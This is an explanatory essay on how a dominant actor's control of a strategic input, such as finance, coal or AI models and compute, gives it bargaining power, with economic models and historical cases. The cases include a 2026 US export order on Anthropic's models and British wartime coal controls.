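# Control of a strategic input by one dominant actor, and how it can be checked

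## What makes an input strategic, and what does its controller gain?

A strategic input is a good, service or technology that others need for important activities and cannot quickly replace. Steam navies needed coal, for example, and most nuclear power stations today need enriched uranium. Whoever can grant or withhold such an input has power over those who need it, and governments have begun to use that power over AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable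 way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The *controller* of an input is the actor, alone or leading a coalition, that can grant or withhold it. Writers on international politics often call this actor a *hegemon*. Here the controller was the US government, which owned neither model but had legal authority over the company that did. *Dependent parties* are the states or firms that rely on the controller, in this case Anthropic's customers. A dependent party's *outside option* is what it would have left if it refused the controller's terms and lost access. In June, customers' outside options varied a good deal. A programmer could switch to a rival company's model the same afternoon, but a security team that had built its work around Mythos 5, which Anthropic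 describes as better than any other model at finding software flaws, had weaker alternatives.

A *chokepoint* is a stage of supply so concentrated that withholding its output stops or badly slows whatever depends on it. Dependent parties can escape through *replication*, building an independent source of the input or a substitute good enough that they could bear being refused the original. Often they don't try or don't finish, and instead accept a *settlement*, a lasting arrangement that gives them access in return for limits on what they do.

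### Three tests

Very few goods give whoever controls them much power over users. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, conclude from their economic models that most threats are weak and most industries are not strategic, because either the actor making the threat supplies too little of the good or the target can easily find an alternative. An input is strategic only if users need it for something important, a few suppliers (or suppliers under one government's authority) provide most of it, and a substitute is hard to find or build in time.

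International financial services pass all three tests. Modern economies depend on payment systems, settlement and dollar loans. According to Clayton and colleagues, the United States and its allies provide 80 to 90 per cent or more of financial services in many countries, and a bank that loses access to them has few alternatives.

Giant pandas are not a strategic input because they are not important enough. China owns nearly every panda alive and lends them to foreign zoos, which have no other supplier and no substitute, but losing them would do a government very little harm. Grain is important, but its supply is not concentrated enough to make it strategic. In January 1980, the United States stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union over the invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet farmers needed the grain for their livestock, but Argentina and other exporters sold the Soviet Union most of what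 the United States withheld.

Time matters most in the test of substitution, as Russia's payment system illustrates. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. When much heavier financial sanctions came in 2022, their effect was somewhat muted, which Clayton and colleagues attribute partly to those eight years of preparation. A service that passes all three tests for most countries no longer passed all three for Russia, so whether an input is strategic depends on who is using it and when.

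How concentrated a supply is depends on what one counts. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal ones give 4 × 25² = 2,500. In the economics preprint *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) puts the index for the use of leading AI models near 1,150, spread over a dozen providers. That is well below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated, so no single AI company looks like a chokepoint on this measure. But the index counts companies, and in June 2026 a government gave the order. For this purpose, competing providers are one supplier if they are all subject to the same export law.

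Price is also a poor guide to importance. Akimitsu points out that many upstream materials make up such a small share of the final product's cost that a large price rise would barely increase it. The danger is losing the material altogether.

### Why trade that benefits both sides can give one of them power

Trade can leave one country dependent on another even when both chose it and both gain from it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), where he examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports and supplied more than half of its imports, while Bulgaria made up less than 2 per cent of German trade in either direction. If the trade had stopped, Germany would have had to buy its tobacco somewhere else, but Bulgaria would have lost more than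 half of its foreign trade.

The power comes from the difference between what each side would lose if the trade ended. Hirschman argued that this difference depends on how much the weaker country gains from the trade, how long and painful the adjustment would be without it, and how powerful the domestic groups with an interest in it are. Exporters who depend on one foreign market, for example, will lobby their own government to stay on good terms with the country that controls it. A state can therefore buy influence by paying its partner good prices, since this gives the partner more to lose.

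Hirschman called this the *influence effect* and distinguished it from the *supply effect*, the older and simpler idea that trade strengthens a country, above all in war, by bringing it goods such as oil, metals and food. A government concerned with supply builds stockpiles and buys from places that an enemy cannot cut off, while one that wants influence looks for partners who would suffer without its trade because they would find it hard to trade elsewhere. The two aims can conflict. If the distinction carries over to modern technology, a country with the best computer chips has to choose between keeping each chip to strengthen its own laboratories and selling it to make foreigners rely on its supply.

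Hirschman's 1945 book received little attention when it was published, as Eichengreen recalls in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, and economists have only recently begun to study it seriously. *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a test of its predictions by Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. This counts against inferring a country's power from its national income alone, and it fits Hirschman's argument that the pattern of trade matters as well as its volume.

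In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman qualified his earlier argument by noting that attention is unequal too. The dependent country thinks about the relationship constantly and the dominant one hardly at all, so the weaker country may work harder to get out than the stronger one works to keep it in. A large difference in losses is therefore much better evidence of who would suffer from a cut-off tomorrow than of who will be dependent in ten years.

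### Cutting others off, and watching what passes through

Hirschman thought mainly about pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) applies the argument to networks, where a state that controls a hub can have power over countries it trades very little with, because their dealings with everyone else run through that hub.

Such a hub can form without anyone planning it. In the 1970s the New York bank that became Citibank developed a system for sending payment instructions between banks and hoped other banks would pay to use it. European banks and American competitors feared depending on a rival's system, so they built a cooperative one, SWIFT, which carried its first message in 1977. Each bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the next. The banks had avoided a small dependence on a rival but came to depend heavily on SWIFT, which by 2016 was handling more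 than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

A government with authority over a hub can deny access or penalise those who use it, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*. It can also read what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few central observers can watch everyone. Britain could do both before 1914. Its position at the centre of shipping, finance and insurance let its military planners see where strategic goods were going, and its near monopoly of international communications let them plan how to stop the traffic. Germany responded by working on wireless, an early attempt at replication.

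A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The American government can demand information from the internet's main companies without its allies' consent, but in Farrell and Newman's account it lacks the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. In financial messaging it can do both, but only if the Europeans agree, because SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels. Being able to monitor use also matters because a controller that can see who uses an input, and for what, can enforce conditions that it otherwise couldn't.

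Not everyone accepts that hubs give lasting power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence set the terms of this debate in the 1970s, held that global networks have several possible hubs and that lopsided dependence tends to even out as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that networks reinforce themselves, because a challenger has to persuade a great many users to move at once. They support this with two case histories, finance and the internet, offered as a check on plausibility. They also allow that networks can change in the longer term, so the disagreement is partly about how long change takes. In Russian payments, it took about eight years under strong government pressure.

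### A single demand or a standing arrangement

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network for a "bargaining advantage". The controller usually wants something other than to cut off the input. Clayton and colleagues write that it may ask for money, better prices, surcharges on loans, tariffs or quotas against a third country, or political concessions. It may also ask for information, as when the United States pressed the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

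Pressing a bank for records is one-off coercion, in which the controller makes a demand backed by a threat and the matter can end once the target complies or refuses. China's Belt and Road Initiative, as Clayton and colleagues describe it, is closer to an ongoing arrangement. Borrowing countries receive loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods as a package, and they stand to lose all of it if they default. In exchange for the package, China may ask them to align with it on geopolitical questions for as long as the relationship lasts.

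For a one-off demand to work, the threatened loss only has to outweigh the demand at the time. For a settlement to last, access has to remain worth the concessions year after year, even though the dependent party has time to look for substitutes. The controller also has to be able to tell whether the dependent party is keeping its promises. And the dependent party has to believe that keeping them will protect its supply, which is hard if the controller has just cut someone off without warning.

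The June order involved some of both. It began as an abrupt cut-off, and by the end Anthropic had published a list of continuing commitments to the US government, including early access to new models for official testers and a share of its computing power for government research. Anthropic says some of these commitments restate existing practice. The foreign customers who had lost access were not parties to the order or the commitments.

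### Two views of a dominant power

Scholars of international politics have long disagreed about whether such arrangements are good for the dependent parties. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s went so deep because no country acted as stabiliser. A stabiliser had to keep a market open for goods that nobody else would buy, go on lending when private lenders stopped, and supply cash in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling to take over. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), gave the dominant state a more selfish motive. In his account, it provides security and enforces the rules of trade because it profits from them, and others benefit too, until the cost of keeping order exceeds its means. The general claim that an open and stable world economy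 needs one dominant power became known as hegemonic stability theory.

In a 1991 article on global communications, Stephen Krasner pointed out that there are usually many possible sets of common rules, each better for everyone than having none, but each favouring somebody different. Power determines which set is adopted and who takes part in the choice, so a weak state may be better off under the rules and still have good reason to resent them. Farrell and Newman call the article the classic critique of the emphasis on mutual gains.

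John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) falls somewhere between these positions. A state that has just won a great war can impose its will, but doing so takes a lot of resources and frightens other states. It does better, he argued, to limit its own power through institutions that give weaker states a say in decisions, because they will then consent to an order that still suits the leader and may outlast its supremacy. Clayton and colleagues read the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization in much the same way, as a promise by the United States and other dominant powers not to exploit their power too far.

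Duncan Snidal's 1985 criticism of hegemonic stability theory is the most damaging one for this subject. The theory treats order as a public good, which nobody can be excluded from and which the dominant state therefore ends up paying for. Snidal argued that a dominant state can exclude others from much of what it provides, so it can charge them, and that a small group of states might supply the same things together. A strategic input is nearly the opposite of a public good, since the controller's power comes entirely from the ability to exclude. Kindleberger's case is strongest where the controller keeps supplying everyone in a crisis, and it weakens as access comes to depend on obedience.

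### What AI compute consists of

AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and the processing they supply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, single it out because the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy, whereas hardware is physical and a supplier can withhold it. The calculations run on *accelerator chips*, which were developed from graphics processors and do very many simple sums at once. Companies such as Nvidia design these chips but mostly leave manufacturing to a *foundry*, a factory that produces other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. It prints the circuits onto silicon with *lithography machines*, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced of these, which use extreme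 ultraviolet light. An accelerator also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Three firms make essentially all of it. Joining the processor and memory into one unit is a separate step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go by the thousand into data centres, whose owners either use them or rent them out by the hour over the internet. In this *cloud rental*, the customer never takes possession of a chip and can be on another continent, while the provider can record how much computing each account uses and close the account at any time.

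## How much can the controller demand, and when does restraint pay?

A cloud provider that is free to close a customer's account still can't charge whatever it likes to keep it open, because above some price the customer would rather do without. Governments that control a strategic input face the same limit. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds an economic model around this limit to work out how much a controller can get, how dependent countries will respond, and when the controller does better by asking for less.

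### Three steps and one limit

The model has three steps. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, knowing that the controller may threaten those firms later. It can, for instance, subsidise a home supplier or limit how much its firms buy from the controller. Such measures, which weaken the controller's threats in advance, are *anti-coercion policy*. Second, the controller makes each foreign firm an offer that the firm can accept or refuse but not negotiate. The controller may want money, a political favour, or a change in what the firm buys and from whom, and it will cut off any firm that refuses. Third, the firms decide, and then produce with whatever inputs they still have. The order matters because governments can't change their policies once the threats begin, so a country that has no payment system of its own by then can't build one in time.

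A firm will accept the offer only if complying costs it no more than losing access would. This is the *participation constraint*:

V − T ≥ V°

Here V is what the firm earns with access to the input, T is what it hands over to the controller, and V° is its outside option, or what it would earn without access. Suppose a bank earns 100 a year using the controller's payment system and would earn 60 without it. The bank will accept demands that cost it up to 40 a year and refuse anything more. This gap of 40 is the controller's power over the bank. In the model, the controller uses all of it because it gains nothing by leaving the bank with more than 60.

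The controller can widen the gap by improving its own service or making the alternatives worse. Low prices can do both, because they attract foreign buyers and keep rival suppliers small. Clayton and colleagues show that a country seeking influence may do better to subsidise its exports, and they offer this as a possible reason for China to keep its manufactured goods cheap. In textbook trade theory, by contrast, a country with market power should tax its exports to raise their price.

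The controller can demand less when its target may be able to evade a cut-off. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) note in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that Russia seems to have kept obtaining many Western products through Turkey and Central Asia despite sanctions. If the bank has an even chance of getting round a cut-off, refusing is worth 80 to it on average, so the controller can demand only 20.

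The participation constraint limits how much a demand can hurt the target, but the controller can gain far more than the target loses. When the United States pressed European telecoms operators to stop buying equipment from Huawei, each operator had only its own costs to consider. But a network technology becomes less useful as fewer people adopt it, so each operator that stopped buying also made Huawei's equipment less attractive to buyers the United States couldn't press. A controller therefore gains most from pressing small targets that ignore their effect on everyone else. Governments are harder to press because they consider the effect on their whole economy, and governments that bargain together, as the European Union's members try to, are harder still.

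### Why joint threats are stronger

Losing two inputs is usually worse than losing one, so a controller that can withhold both can demand more. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) identify a second, less obvious advantage, which arises because contracts between countries are hard to enforce. A lender can't easily take a foreign government to court, so it relies mostly on the government's wish to borrow again.

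Suppose, for illustration, that future loans from the controller are worth 70 to a government, and that buying the controller's manufactured goods is worth another 60. If a default would end only the loans, the controller can safely lend up to 70, because the government would gain by defaulting on anything larger. If the controller links the two relationships, so that a default also ends the trade in goods, the government would lose 130 by defaulting, and the controller can safely lend up to that amount. The government gets the bigger loan it wanted, and the controller can ask for something in return. China's Belt and Road packages work this way, and the concessions expected in return often include votes at the United Nations or refusing to recognise Taiwan.

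In this model, the controller never loses by linking as many relationships as it can. The target doesn't lose either, because a government that turns down the linked deal can still borrow on the old terms. But a target that defies a threat to cut off existing supplies ends up worse off than before. Repeating such threats also weakens them. A bank that hands over 40 every year keeps only the 60 it could have earned elsewhere, so it has little reason to protect the relationship, and refusing once may free it from later demands.

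### Why the last few per cent of supply matter most

To estimate power, one has to estimate how badly the target would do without the input. A firm that loses some of its foreign suppliers will turn to the others, and the harm depends on how much supply is left and how well it serves. Take all the foreign supplies of one input that a country buys, which trade economists call a basket. Let ω be the share of the basket that the controller can withhold. Let σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measure how easily buyers can replace one country's version with another's, with higher numbers meaning easier. Clayton and colleagues use a standard formula from trade theory, in which losing the controlled share multiplies the price of the basket by

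(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

"Price" here means the cost of getting the same use out of a basket with fewer things in it. The remaining suppliers needn't charge any more than before. For goods, Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6, and for financial services, which are much harder to replace, they set it at 1.78. The formula then gives these multiples:

| | Controller holds 50% | Controller holds 85% | Controller holds 95% |
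|---|---|---|---|
| Goods (σ = 6) | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.82 |
| Financial services (σ = 1.78) | 2.4 | 11 | 47 |

A controller with 95 per cent of the foreign supply of some good can make the basket 82 per cent more expensive. With the same share of financial services, it can make the basket 47 times as expensive, which for most users is effectively the same as losing it.

These results depend heavily on σ, and elasticities of this kind are hard to estimate. The figure of 1.78 is a weighted average of estimates for financial services proper (1.6) and insurance (2.2). If the controller holds 85 per cent, the basket would become about 24 times as expensive under the first estimate and about 5 times as expensive under the second. Finance gives the controller much more power than goods in both cases, but the exact multiple is very uncertain.

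A dearer basket matters only as much as the country relies on it, so the full measure also takes in how much the country spends on the input and how far home suppliers can fill the gap. Clayton and colleagues' equation becomes simple enough to work by hand if the elasticity between home and foreign supplies is set to 1, which means that buyers spend the same fraction of their money on foreign supplies however dear these become:

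power = [β/(1 − β)] × spending share × foreign share × [1/(σ − 1)] × ln(1/(1 − ω))

The spending share is the fraction of firms' total input spending that goes on this input, and the foreign share is the fraction of spending on this input that goes abroad. β describes how quickly returns diminish as firms expand. Clayton and colleagues set β at 0.8, which makes the first term 4, so a 1 per cent rise in the cost of all inputs lowers profits by about 4 per cent.

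In an invented country, firms spend 2 per cent of their input budget on financial services and buy 90 per cent of those services abroad, and σ is 2. If the controller holds 90 per cent of the foreign supply, its power is about 0.166. If its share falls to 80 per cent, its power falls by about 0.050, to 0.116. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent lowers its power by only about 0.013. The first fall reduces power nearly four times as much because it doubles the foreign supply that the controller does not hold, from 10 to 20 per cent of the total, while the second increases that supply by only a fifth.

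This measure defines power as the fall in the logarithm of firms' profits, so a value of 0.166 means profits would drop by about 15 per cent. National income would fall much less, by about 3 per cent in a simple version of the model where profits make up a fifth of income. That is still a heavy loss from an input that accounts for 2 per cent of firms' spending.

The same arithmetic explains why controllers look for allies. If two suppliers each held 45 per cent of the invented country's foreign finance, each would have a power of about 0.043 acting alone. Together they would have 0.166, nearly twice the sum of their separate powers. The United States gains in this way when it brings SWIFT into its financial sanctions.

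The toy formula also explains why a small rival can greatly weaken a controller. Clayton and colleagues argue that American officials are wrong to take comfort from China's tiny share of world finance, and the formula supports them. If an alternative supplier grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market, the controller's power halves. Growth from 10 to 19 per cent removes only a little over a quarter of what remains. But Clayton and colleagues go too far when they write that a controller with 95 per cent of the market can dictate any terms, while at 85 per cent its leverage rapidly dissipates. In the formula, that fall removes 37 per cent of the controller's power, which is a lot for ten points but leaves it with most of what it had.

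All of this assumes that the target can buy more from the remaining suppliers at their existing prices. That is reasonable when the controller cuts off one small country, but much less so when it cuts off many countries at once or when the remaining suppliers are already selling everything they can make.

### What the 2019 figures show

Clayton and colleagues applied the fuller version of their measure to trade and production data for 2019, the last year before the pandemic distorted the data. They found that finance was an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power came from manufacturing. Chinese finance played a significant role only in Singapore. Distance also mattered, as the United States had strong power over nearby Mexico and China over nearby Vietnam.

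They then repeated the exercise for two coalitions. The American one included the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Taiwan, among others, and the Chinese one added Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran. The largest losses the American coalition could inflict were several times the largest the Chinese one could. Finance also accounted for a larger share of the American coalition's power than of the United States' power alone, because the coalition's members together supplied nearly all the finance in many countries. Singapore was one of the few large financial centres outside the coalition, and persuading it to join would have raised American power considerably.

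These are calculations of what countries would lose, since in most cases nobody carried out the threat. They also treat goods and non-financial services as one large category, which can hide a chokepoint. Clayton and colleagues mention that China may hold a very high share of rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need. The calculations also include only direct purchases, so Chinese parts inside a Vietnamese product count as Vietnamese.

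A controller's most effective threats are hard to find in trade data because the target gives in and trade continues. Clayton and colleagues therefore used AI language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for threats, including those not yet carried out. Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, and Chinese firms responded to US controls on semiconductors by doing more research at home. Both responses fit the model, though the evidence comes from what companies and analysts chose to tell investors.

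### How self-protection can leave everyone worse off

If the controller always takes everything a dependent country gains from its service, the country is no better off with the service than without it. Its government therefore has no reason to care how good the service is, only how well the country would manage without it.

Clayton and colleagues apply this to payment systems. The controller's system works better as more banks around the world join it, and a home system works better as more domestic banks join. When a domestic bank sends business through the controller's system, the home system loses business and works less well, which weakens the country's outside option. In this version of the model, the government's best policy is to ban the controller's system outright and subsidise the home one.

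Every other government also leaves the shared payment system to protect itself. Each departure makes the system less useful to those who remain and so encourages the next, which Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop". The controller loses all its foreign customers and with them its power, and many small payment systems replace one large one. All the countries end up worse off than if nobody had been able to threaten them and they had used the shared system as much as they liked. The loss arises because each government protects itself without counting the harm its departure does to the others.

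A total ban is an extreme result that depends on the controller taking everything. In the more general version of the model, countries only tend to move away from the controller. The argument also requires that a home supplier would work better with more customers, or that the government can affect prices. Otherwise, the government's best anti-coercion policy is to do nothing and let firms choose.

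If a controller's power comes largely from its last few per cent of market share, a country can be secure without fragmentation. It can greatly reduce that power by moving a small part of its spending, provided it picks the inputs where the controller's share is highest. Many Western companies follow a version of this rule, known as "China + 1", by keeping at least one supplier outside China. The risk of a doom loop, in which frightened governments might go too far, is not a good argument against having a second supplier.

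The model also partly supports the view that a dominant power is a source of order. Without a controller, countries use a shared payment system too little, because each ignores the benefit its use brings to others. A controller takes that benefit into account, because it can demand more when the system is more useful, so it pushes every country to join. But it also discourages home alternatives, which someone acting for the whole world would not do. In the general model, dependent countries could be better or worse off with a controller than without one.

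### How a controller can gain by binding itself

Suppose the bank could earn 70 if the whole country relied on the home payment system, which would then work better than it does now. The bank earns 100 with the foreign system, but its government expects the controller to take 40 of that, leaving 60. The government therefore bans the foreign system, and the bank earns 70 while the controller gets nothing.

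Now suppose the controller binds itself in advance to take no more than 10 per cent of what the bank earns. With access to the foreign system, the bank earns 100 and keeps 90, which is better than 70, so the government allows it to join. The controller gets 10, and both are better off. A limit of 35 per cent would leave the bank only 65, so the government would keep the ban. A promise to take nothing would bring the bank in but earn the controller nothing, so the best limit for the controller is between zero and 35 per cent.

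Clayton and colleagues prove the same result in their model of payments. If the controller commits to taking a small enough fraction, it does better than it would without the commitment, and every dependent country does better than under full fragmentation. Countries use the shared system exactly as much as they would if there were no controller, but they pay the controller for it. Rules that bind the controller therefore help it even if they bind nobody else, and Clayton and colleagues base their view of the postwar institutions on this reasoning.

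The model doesn't explain why the controller would keep its word. Once the bank has joined and the home system has declined, the controller could take 40 after all. A sensible government will foresee this and won't let its home system decline because of a promise alone. Restraint therefore benefits the controller only if something holds it to that restraint, and the benefit is greatest while dependent countries are still deciding whether to build alternatives. If those countries have no time left to prepare, the controller gets more today by demanding everything, though other countries will notice.

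Clayton and colleagues suggest that China under Xi Jinping and the United States under Donald Trump have become less committed to the old rules, and that other countries are turning to economic security policies as a result. Another possible reason they give for the recent surge in threats is that industries where scale matters most, such as finance and information technology, have become more important. Their estimates can't separate the two explanations.

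### Dependence without influence

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, argued that having less to lose than the other side does not automatically give a state political influence. A state can use economic ties for political influence only if both sides gain more by trading economic benefits for political concessions than by bargaining over the economic benefits alone.

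In the bank example, the controller could charge 40 in fees. If it also wants the bank to stop serving a rival country, and stopping would cost the bank 25, it can charge only 15. It will make that exchange only if it values the political result at more than 25. A controller that already charges as much as its customers will pay must therefore lower its price to get political favours. This is consistent with the participation constraint, because fees and concessions use up the same gap. The 2019 estimates thus put a ceiling on what a controller could demand, but we can't tell from them whether it will get political influence or only money.

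How much the controller can demand also depends on whether the target is an ally or an adversary. Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that an adversary expects further conflict and fears that conceding will weaken it in the next dispute and invite more demands, so it will bear heavy losses to avoid giving way. An ally has less to fear and concedes more easily. Yet the controller is readier to threaten adversaries, so it uses economic pressure mostly on the states that resist it best. For an adversary, the participation constraint must therefore include the later losses it expects from complying, which a calculation based on one year's trade leaves out.

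Two episodes from 1956 seem to bear this out. In July the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan dam, and Egypt, which was not an ally, moved closer to the Soviet Union. Egypt also nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. As speculators sold the pound, the United States threatened to sell its holdings of sterling and to block emergency loans to Britain, including from the International Monetary Fund. Britain, a close ally, withdrew its troops. But a difference in outside options would explain the outcomes just as well, because Egypt could turn to Moscow for its dam, while Britain had nowhere else to find the dollars it needed within weeks.

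### The cost to the controller, and what the model leaves out

In the basic model, the controller loses nothing by cutting off a single firm, because each firm is too small to matter. But if it cuts off a whole country, its own companies lose sales and may have to find other buyers at lower prices. The target may therefore decide that the threat is a bluff. Clayton and colleagues answer that a controller usually deals with many targets over many years, so it may accept a loss in one case to make the others believe its threats. That is plausible for a state that makes such threats regularly, but much less so for one whose exporters would lose their largest market.

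Governments often impose sanctions, even though in a model where both sides know everything, the controller would never ask for more than the target would accept and so would never have to carry out a sanction. One reason they do is that the controller can't be sure how much the target values what it is asked to give up, and larger demands are more likely to be refused. Another is that the controller may want the damage itself. The 2022 sanctions on Russia may have begun as a failed threat against the invasion, but once the invasion had happened they also served to weaken the Russian economy. A controller with that aim has no reason to leave the target anything, so the argument for restraint is much weaker.

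The fragmentation result and the 2019 estimates also assume a single controller. If there were two, a country under pressure from one could turn to the other. This would improve its outside option but might leave it dependent on a new supplier. A supplement to *A Framework for Geoeconomics* extends that earlier model to several competing controllers, but Clayton and colleagues leave the effect of this competition on anti-coercion policy to later work.

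The other large simplification is how the model treats time. The estimates describe a medium run in which firms have fully switched to the best remaining suppliers but nobody has had time to build new ones. Losses could be much worse in the first weeks after a cut-off, because firms need time to switch, and much smaller after some years, once new factories or payment systems have opened. The model doesn't include the time it takes to build them, so it can't be used to estimate how long a controller's power will last.

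## What terms did Britain attach to coal and the United States to satellite launches?

A shipowner whose steamer ran low on coal in 1916 needed more within days, whereas France and West Germany had years to look for another rocket after they asked the United States to launch a satellite in 1968. Europe's own rocket first flew in December 1979. Shipowners accepted Britain's terms, and the Europeans accepted those of the United States, while they had no alternative, but only the Europeans had time to build one.

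### Coal for every ship in the fleet or for none

Most merchant ships in 1914 ran on steam and had to refuel, or *bunker*, at ports. Britain exported more coal than any other country and ruled many of those ports, so it could deny a foreign ship fuel in Gibraltar or Singapore. It could also influence depots in other countries, because many of them sold British coal. On 2 June 1916 the London coal brokers James Burness and Sons (1916) told the Paris trading house Worms that steamers would get no coal in South American ports, or at Delagoa Bay in Portuguese East Africa, unless they were on the authorities' White List. The brokers assumed that any depot which ignored the list would struggle to get its next shipment from Britain.

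To qualify for coal, an owner had to agree that no ship he owned, chartered or controlled would trade with an enemy port, or carry cargo that came from an enemy country or was going to one, according to a British statement reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*. In *The Chargé in Great Britain (Laughlin) to the Secretary of State*, the American chargé d'affaires in London passed on the Foreign Office's reasons for insisting on the whole fleet. The first was that the arrangement was worth more to both sides the more ships it covered. The second was that if an owner could sell a ship freely, it might go on receiving coal after passing to someone who had refused or broken the conditions. Owners therefore had to consult the British government before selling or chartering out a ship, and officials around the world kept one another informed of every ship that joined or left the list.

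Covering an owner's whole fleet also made cheating expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner of ten ships could earn an extra £5,000 by sending one of them to a German port, and that losing British coal would cost him £3,000 a ship. He would gain £2,000 if Britain refused coal only to that ship, but lose £25,000 if it refused coal to all ten.

The conditions spread from one company to the next because Britain agreed to a charter only if the company hiring the ship accepted them too. In December 1916 the US State Department complained in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)* that American lines could not hire neutral ships covered by the agreement without binding every ship they owned to the conditions. The department saw this as an attempt to get control of all neutral shipping. The British reply reached Washington the following month in *The Ambassador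 in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*. The Foreign Office preferred not to discuss the word "control", but said that a large majority of neutral shipowners in every European country had accepted the conditions and must therefore find them advantageous.

That inference is weak, because acceptance shows only that owners preferred coal with conditions to no coal, as they would have under almost any terms that let them sail at a profit. They did get something of value, since a ship with an assured fuel supply could earn more in wartime than one without. But Britain was also responsible for the alternative, having no coal, that made the offer attractive.

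The pressure led several shipping lines to give up regular services between Scandinavia and Germany's Baltic ports, a route on which the British navy had little chance of stopping them. American ports were the obvious source of coal outside British control, but that coal became harder to get once the United States entered the war in April 1917. According to rules in the US State Department's records, the Americans then required reports from those who owned, managed or chartered a neutral ship before they would approve its fuel.

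### A Dutch company that answered for the country's imports

Conditions on coal could keep a neutral ship out of Hamburg, but they couldn't stop its cargo from landing in Rotterdam and going up the Rhine to Germany. Before the war, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had dropped a plan to invade the Netherlands because he wanted it to stay neutral and serve as the "windpipe" through which Germany could keep importing. *Neutrality in the balance* (Kruizinga, 2005) describes how this left the Dutch under threat from both sides, since Britain could stop their food at sea and Germany could invade if they closed this route.

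Britain acted first, claiming in August 1914 the right to seize food on its way to a neutral port if it was really meant for the enemy's government or forces. By the end of the month it had detained 52 ships. It eventually released most of them, but proving that a cargo was for Dutch use took so long that Dutch industry suffered. The Dutch government agreed to buy grain itself and guarantee that none of it would go on to Germany. It would not give the same guarantee for everything else, because a treaty obliged it to leave traffic on the Rhine free and because Germany would have treated a general ban as a hostile act.

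The Dutch were less opposed in private. Their minister in London told the British foreign secretary that he personally thought his government would be glad if Britain stopped cargoes bound for Germany, since that would spare the Netherlands a quarrel with Germany.

The United States, then also neutral, helped Britain tighten the pressure. Robert Lansing, a senior State Department lawyer, wanted to protect American exports to countries such as the Netherlands. In September 1914 he suggested to the British ambassador that Britain add food and other goods to its list of absolute *contraband*, the goods that a country at war could always seize on their way to its enemy. The neutral governments would then have to negotiate or go hungry. Britain issued a much longer list on 29 October, and four days later it said it would detain all cereals, rice, flour and meat bound for the Netherlands unless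 someone guaranteed their final destination.

On 10 November a committee of Dutch businessmen met the country's seven largest shipping companies and agreed that a private company could give the guarantee. They founded it on 24 November as the Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT). The American dispatch *The Consul General at Rotterdam (Listoe) to the Secretary of State* reported that six leading banks and bankers and twelve shipowners backed it. Because the Trust was private, it could promise that goods would not reach Germany without breaking the Dutch state's treaties.

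The Trust required anyone who wanted to import contraband from overseas to sign a contract promising not to re-export it to Germany or its allies, and to pay a large deposit, according to 1914-1918-online's *Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT)* (2014). The goods travelled in the Trust's name, and the shipping lines agreed not to carry contraband without its guarantee. Britain let these cargoes through after a short inspection in a British port. It no longer had to investigate thousands of Dutch merchants, because it could hold one company responsible for all of them, and that company knew the merchants far better than any British official did.

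It is uncertain who thought of this. Francis Oppenheimer, the British commercial attaché, claimed in his memoirs that he had suggested it to the Dutch committee on 23 October, and that one member, Joost van Vollenhoven, liked the idea and persuaded the other members. Kruizinga doubts this account because the committee had rejected much the same request from Oppenheimer in September, and British policy was still to press the Dutch government itself. The entry in 1914-1918-online credits the Dutch trade minister and the banker Cornelis van Aalst. If that is right, the dependent party designed its own monitoring system to avoid something worse.

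### What got through, and what the Dutch thought of the bargain

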